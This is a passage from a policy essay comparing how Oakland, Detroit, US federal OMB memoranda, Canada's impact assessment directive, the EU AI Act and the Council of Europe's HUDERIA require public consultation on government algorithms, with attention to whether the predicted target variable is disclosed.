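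In 2021 the council went further and banned predictive policing, on the grounds that it "uses arrest data that can encode patterns of racist policing behavior". Lum and Isaac had demonstrated this problem with Oakland's own drug arrests. The ban covers any algorithm that uses existing data to forecast where or when crime is likely, or who is likely to be connected to it. It therefore rules out all these targets, whatever label the developer chooses. It does not cover software that only maps past crime, although officers who follow such a map may return to the same streets.

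The ordinance probably would not cover most of the systems described in earlier sections. It applies to surveillance technology and exempts many ordinary city databases, so a model that ranked tenants for rent help using the city's own files might never come before the commission.

### The lawsuit over missing documents

Anyone can ask a court to enforce the ordinance, and a person the city surveils unlawfully can recover at least $1,000. In 2021 the advocacy group Secure Justice went to court. Pandey and Saxena write that it accused the police department and the City Attorney's Office of breaking the ordinance by withholding documents the commission had requested. They add that the commission's nine volunteers had no full-time staff to gather information from city departments.

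A petition points to a weakness in the procedure, though it does not prove a violation. For new technology, the 90 days run from when staff submit their report, so a department that answered questions slowly could reach the council without the commission's recommendation. The rule for technology already in use is stricter. If the commission misses its deadline and the council has not approved the technology within four meetings, the city must stop using it until the council approves it.

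### Detroit bought first

Pandey and Saxena report that Detroit's police signed a contract for facial recognition software in 2017 without public input or council approval. Residents could testify on the contract only when the council was deciding whether to extend it. At a meeting in September 2020, the organiser Tawana Petty said that the city was using a racially biased technology on Black residents while mostly white cities were banning it. The council voted to extend the contract. One member, James Tate, explained that victims of crime wanted every available tool. The dispute was over whether the police should have the system at all, a question that is harder to reopen once a department has bought the system and come to rely on it.

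Detroit's city council passed its own ordinance, Community Input Over Government Surveillance (CIOGS), in 2021. The city's *CIOGS Surveillance Technology Process Outline* (2025) explains that the council must approve new surveillance technology before the city acquires it. The council must also find that the technology will not have a disparate impact on any community, which, as written, is a stricter test than Oakland's.

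Both cities make an exception for emergencies, which they call "exigent circumstances". Oakland defines these as a danger of death or serious injury, or a threat to evidence about either. Oakland staff must return the technology within seven days unless the council approves it or grants more time, and must report its use to the commission. Detroit's ordinance does not define the term and lets the police discuss such cases with the council in private, according to BridgeDetroit's *Detroiters get oversight of surveillance technology but is it enough*. Petty, an early supporter of the law, called this "a predictable slippery slope".

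Two years after the law passed, BridgeDetroit reported that the law had "largely failed to create oversight" and that police surveillance tools had multiplied. Advocates blamed loopholes and missing data reports, and some council members were working with community groups on reforms. Departments still use the procedure. *City CIOGS Spec Reports and Documents* lists a report on bus cameras that the transport department filed in July 2025.

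### Two federal memoranda

The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), part of the White House, sets rules for how US federal agencies use AI. These rules do not bind states or counties, so they would not have covered Pennsylvania's sentencing instrument or the Allegheny tool. Under the Biden administration, OMB issued *Advancing Governance, Innovation, and Risk Management for Agency Use of Artificial Intelligence* (M-24-10) in 2024. The Trump administration replaced it in April 2025 with M-25-21, the current memorandum.

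| | M-24-10 (2024) | M-25-21 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Consultation | Agencies "must consult affected communities" and seek public feedback where appropriate | Agencies must give users and the public an option to submit feedback, where appropriate |
| Stage | Design, development and use | Design, development and use |
| Methods, such as hearings | Agencies must take appropriate steps to seek input | Agencies are "recommended" to do so |
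| If feedback shows more harm than good | The agency should not use the AI | No equivalent |
| Target variable | Should be reliably measurable and represent the desired outcome | Impact assessments must use "target variables that anticipate real-world outcomes" |
| Alternatives | The agency should show that AI suits the task better than other strategies | The agency compares AI with its existing processes |

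In *The OMB Artificial Intelligence Memoranda*, Friedler and Selbst (2025) stress how much the second memorandum kept from the first, the 2024 version to which Friedler contributed, and list public consultation among the practices in both. They are right about the overall structure, including the rule that an agency must stop using a high-impact system that does not meet the minimum requirements. But the consultation duty became much weaker. An agency that must consult has to find the people its system affects, while one that must only accept feedback can put a form on its website, which people who have never heard of the system will not fill in.

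The 2024 memorandum came closer to requiring consultation on the target. It required agencies to seek input on how they carried out the minimum practices. One of these was an impact assessment, and a footnote to the rules for that assessment contained the advice on target variables. An advocate could have argued that an agency therefore had to discuss its target with the public. The 2025 memorandum moves target variables into the main text and changes "should" to "must", but the sentence that mentions them is about keeping impact assessments up to date. It is unclear whether that sentence governs what the model learns to predict or only how the agency measures the results.

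Both versions allow exceptions to the duty. Under M-24-10, an agency that used AI to detect benefit fraud did not have to consult the person it was investigating, though it was supposed to consider asking civil society groups or experts. Amsterdam's Participation Council shows that a representative body can give useful advice on such a system. M-25-21 exempts pilots of limited scale and duration if the agency's chief AI officer certifies them and people can opt in or out when possible. A federal version of the Smart Check pilot might have qualified. The chief AI officer can also waive a requirement that would seriously impede the agency's work, but must normally publish a summary of the reasons.

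M-25-21 was still in force in December 2025. That month, OMB's memorandum on language models, *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025), referred agencies to the requirements in M-25-21.

### What the federal inventory leaves out

Agencies must publish an inventory of their AI systems each year. The 2025 edition listed 3,611 uses at 56 agencies, more than twice the previous year's 1,757, according to Government Executive's *Agencies report over 3,000 AI use cases in 2025* (2026). The form in OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2025) has fields for the problem the system should solve, its outputs, its training data and any demographic variables it uses as features, but no field for its target variable.

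If a federal agency ran the rent-help model from the invented city, it could enter "preventing homelessness" as the problem, "a risk score" as the output and "age" as a demographic feature. A lodger without a written lease could read the whole entry without learning that the model predicts court filings, unless the agency happened to mention this when describing the training data.

For high-impact systems in full use, the form also has a field for how the agency consulted users and the public. Agencies tick options from a list, so the inventory can record that a hearing took place but not what people said there.

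Agencies had until 3 April 2026 to meet the minimum practices. FedScoop contacted 28 agencies for its article *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready*. The Department of Veterans Affairs had filled in all nine risk-management fields, including the one on consultation, for 90 systems. It had also moved four systems back to development or retired them, which exempted them. The Department of Energy reclassified two systems as not high-impact, and the Environmental Protection Agency reclassified one. The departments of Justice, Homeland Security, Health and Human Services, Commerce and Transportation had posted no update.

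Some reclassification was probably reasonable, since one of the Energy systems was Microsoft's office assistant. But agencies decide for themselves which systems are high-impact, and a completed field does not show that an agency listened to anyone.

### Canada's questionnaire

The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* requires federal departments to complete an Algorithmic Impact Assessment and release the results before an automated decision system goes live, and to update the assessment when the system's functionality or scope changes. So a department that changed what its model predicted, as CarCorp did several times, would probably have to revise its published assessment.

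The assessment is a questionnaire that gives one score for the system's impact and another for the measures that reduce its risks. It includes questions about why the department wants to automate and whom it has consulted inside and outside government. Consultation counts towards the second score. If that score reaches 80% of the maximum, the impact score falls by 15%, which can lead to lighter requirements. A department that consulted nobody would lose points but could still launch its system. The department could also answer every question without naming the recorded outcome that its model predicts.

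The directive has applied since 2019, and the Government of Canada's *Amendments to the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* later extended it to internal uses such as hiring. Kaye (2024), in *How Canada's Algorithmic Impact Assessment Process and Algorithm Has Evolved*, names several bodies that have completed assessments, including the Royal Canadian Mounted Police and the veterans' department. These examples show that departments use the process, but not how many systems went live without an assessment.

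### The EU AI Act and HUDERIA

Article 27 of the EU's 2024 AI Act requires public bodies and private providers of public services to assess the effects on fundamental rights before they first use most kinds of high-risk system. Lenders that score people's credit and insurers that price life or health cover have the same duty. The assessment describes how the organisation will use the system, which groups it may affect, what harm it could do them, and how staff will oversee it. The article does not require the organisation to consult those groups, though a recital, which guides interpretation but creates no duty, suggests involving their representatives where appropriate.

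The organisation doing this assessment often buys the system from a developer that has already chosen the target. Under a separate rule, the developer must document what the system is designed to optimise for. This comes close to a duty to explain the target, but the documentation is for regulators, not the public. Public bodies must also enter a summary of their assessment in an EU database, but the section covering policing and migration is closed to the public.

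Article 27 was due to apply from 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing the rules for these systems to December 2027 at the latest. Even under the original timetable, the duty would have applied for only four months, too short a time to produce a meaningful record of compliance.

The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the EU, adopted an assessment method called HUDERIA in November 2024. It has four parts: an analysis of the system's context, engagement with stakeholders, an assessment of risks and impacts, and a plan to reduce them. The first part covers design as well as use, so people could discuss what the system should predict before that is decided. But HUDERIA is guidance that governments may adopt, adapt or ignore, and an objection made under it has no legal effect unless national law provides one.

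| | Who must be asked | When | Effect of a "no" | Must the target be published? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oakland | The commission, then the public | Before seeking bids and before approval | The council must consider it and can refuse | Not by name, but the algorithm must be described |
| Detroit | The public, at a hearing | Before purchase, except in emergencies | The council can refuse | Not by name |
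| US federal, 2025 | Nobody, but people can submit feedback | Design, development and use, where appropriate | The agency takes it into account | No |
| Canada | Nobody | Assessment before launch | None set out | No |
| EU, Article 27 | Nobody | Assessment before first use | None set out | No |
| HUDERIA | Affected people and other stakeholders | From design onwards | None, unless national law adds one | No |

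### The case for lighter duties

In the White House (2025) announcement of the 2025 memoranda, Lynne Parker, one of its science and technology officials, said the memoranda would "remove unnecessary bureaucratic restrictions". Another official, Greg Barbaccia, blamed bureaucracy for a widening gap in the adoption of AI. If a system would answer benefit claims faster, each month of consultation keeps claimants waiting longer. The debate over kidney allocation lasted a decade, which shows how long such delays can become.

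Consultation also takes staff. FEDmanager's *New White House AI Guidance Focuses on American Products, Reviewing Risk* reported that Taka Ariga, a former AI chief at the federal personnel office, welcomed the 2025 memorandum's attention to public consultation but doubted that agencies could deliver it after recent job cuts. Agencies may also need OMB's clearance under the Paperwork Reduction Act before they can survey the public, and both memoranda advise them to check. The Federation of American Scientists found that agencies and vendors struggle to work out when in a purchase to assess the risks.

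The people consulted can tire as well. Oakland's commissioners are volunteers, and Petty told BridgeDetroit that she was "beyond exhausted" by the fight for transparency. If every agency held a hearing on every tool, the few residents with time to attend would have to choose which hearings to go to. Oakland's 2021 amendments partly address this, because staff no longer have to return to the council for technology that already has an approved policy.

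These are good reasons to limit how many systems need a hearing and how long each review can take. Oakland's 90-day deadline, for example, prevents the commission from holding up a project indefinitely. The same reasons are weaker grounds for leaving out the target, because an agency has to choose one anyway. Publishing a paragraph that names the target and the outcomes the agency rejected would cost far less than a full impact assessment. Doing so before inviting bids would also settle a timing question that agencies find difficult.

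Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology, an advocacy group, told FedScoop that agencies had been working since March 2024, two years before the deadline, on practices similar to the federal requirements.

As for fatigue, much of Petty's effort went into opposing a contract that the police had signed before anyone asked residents. A hearing in 2017 would have taken an evening and let residents object before the city paid for the software.
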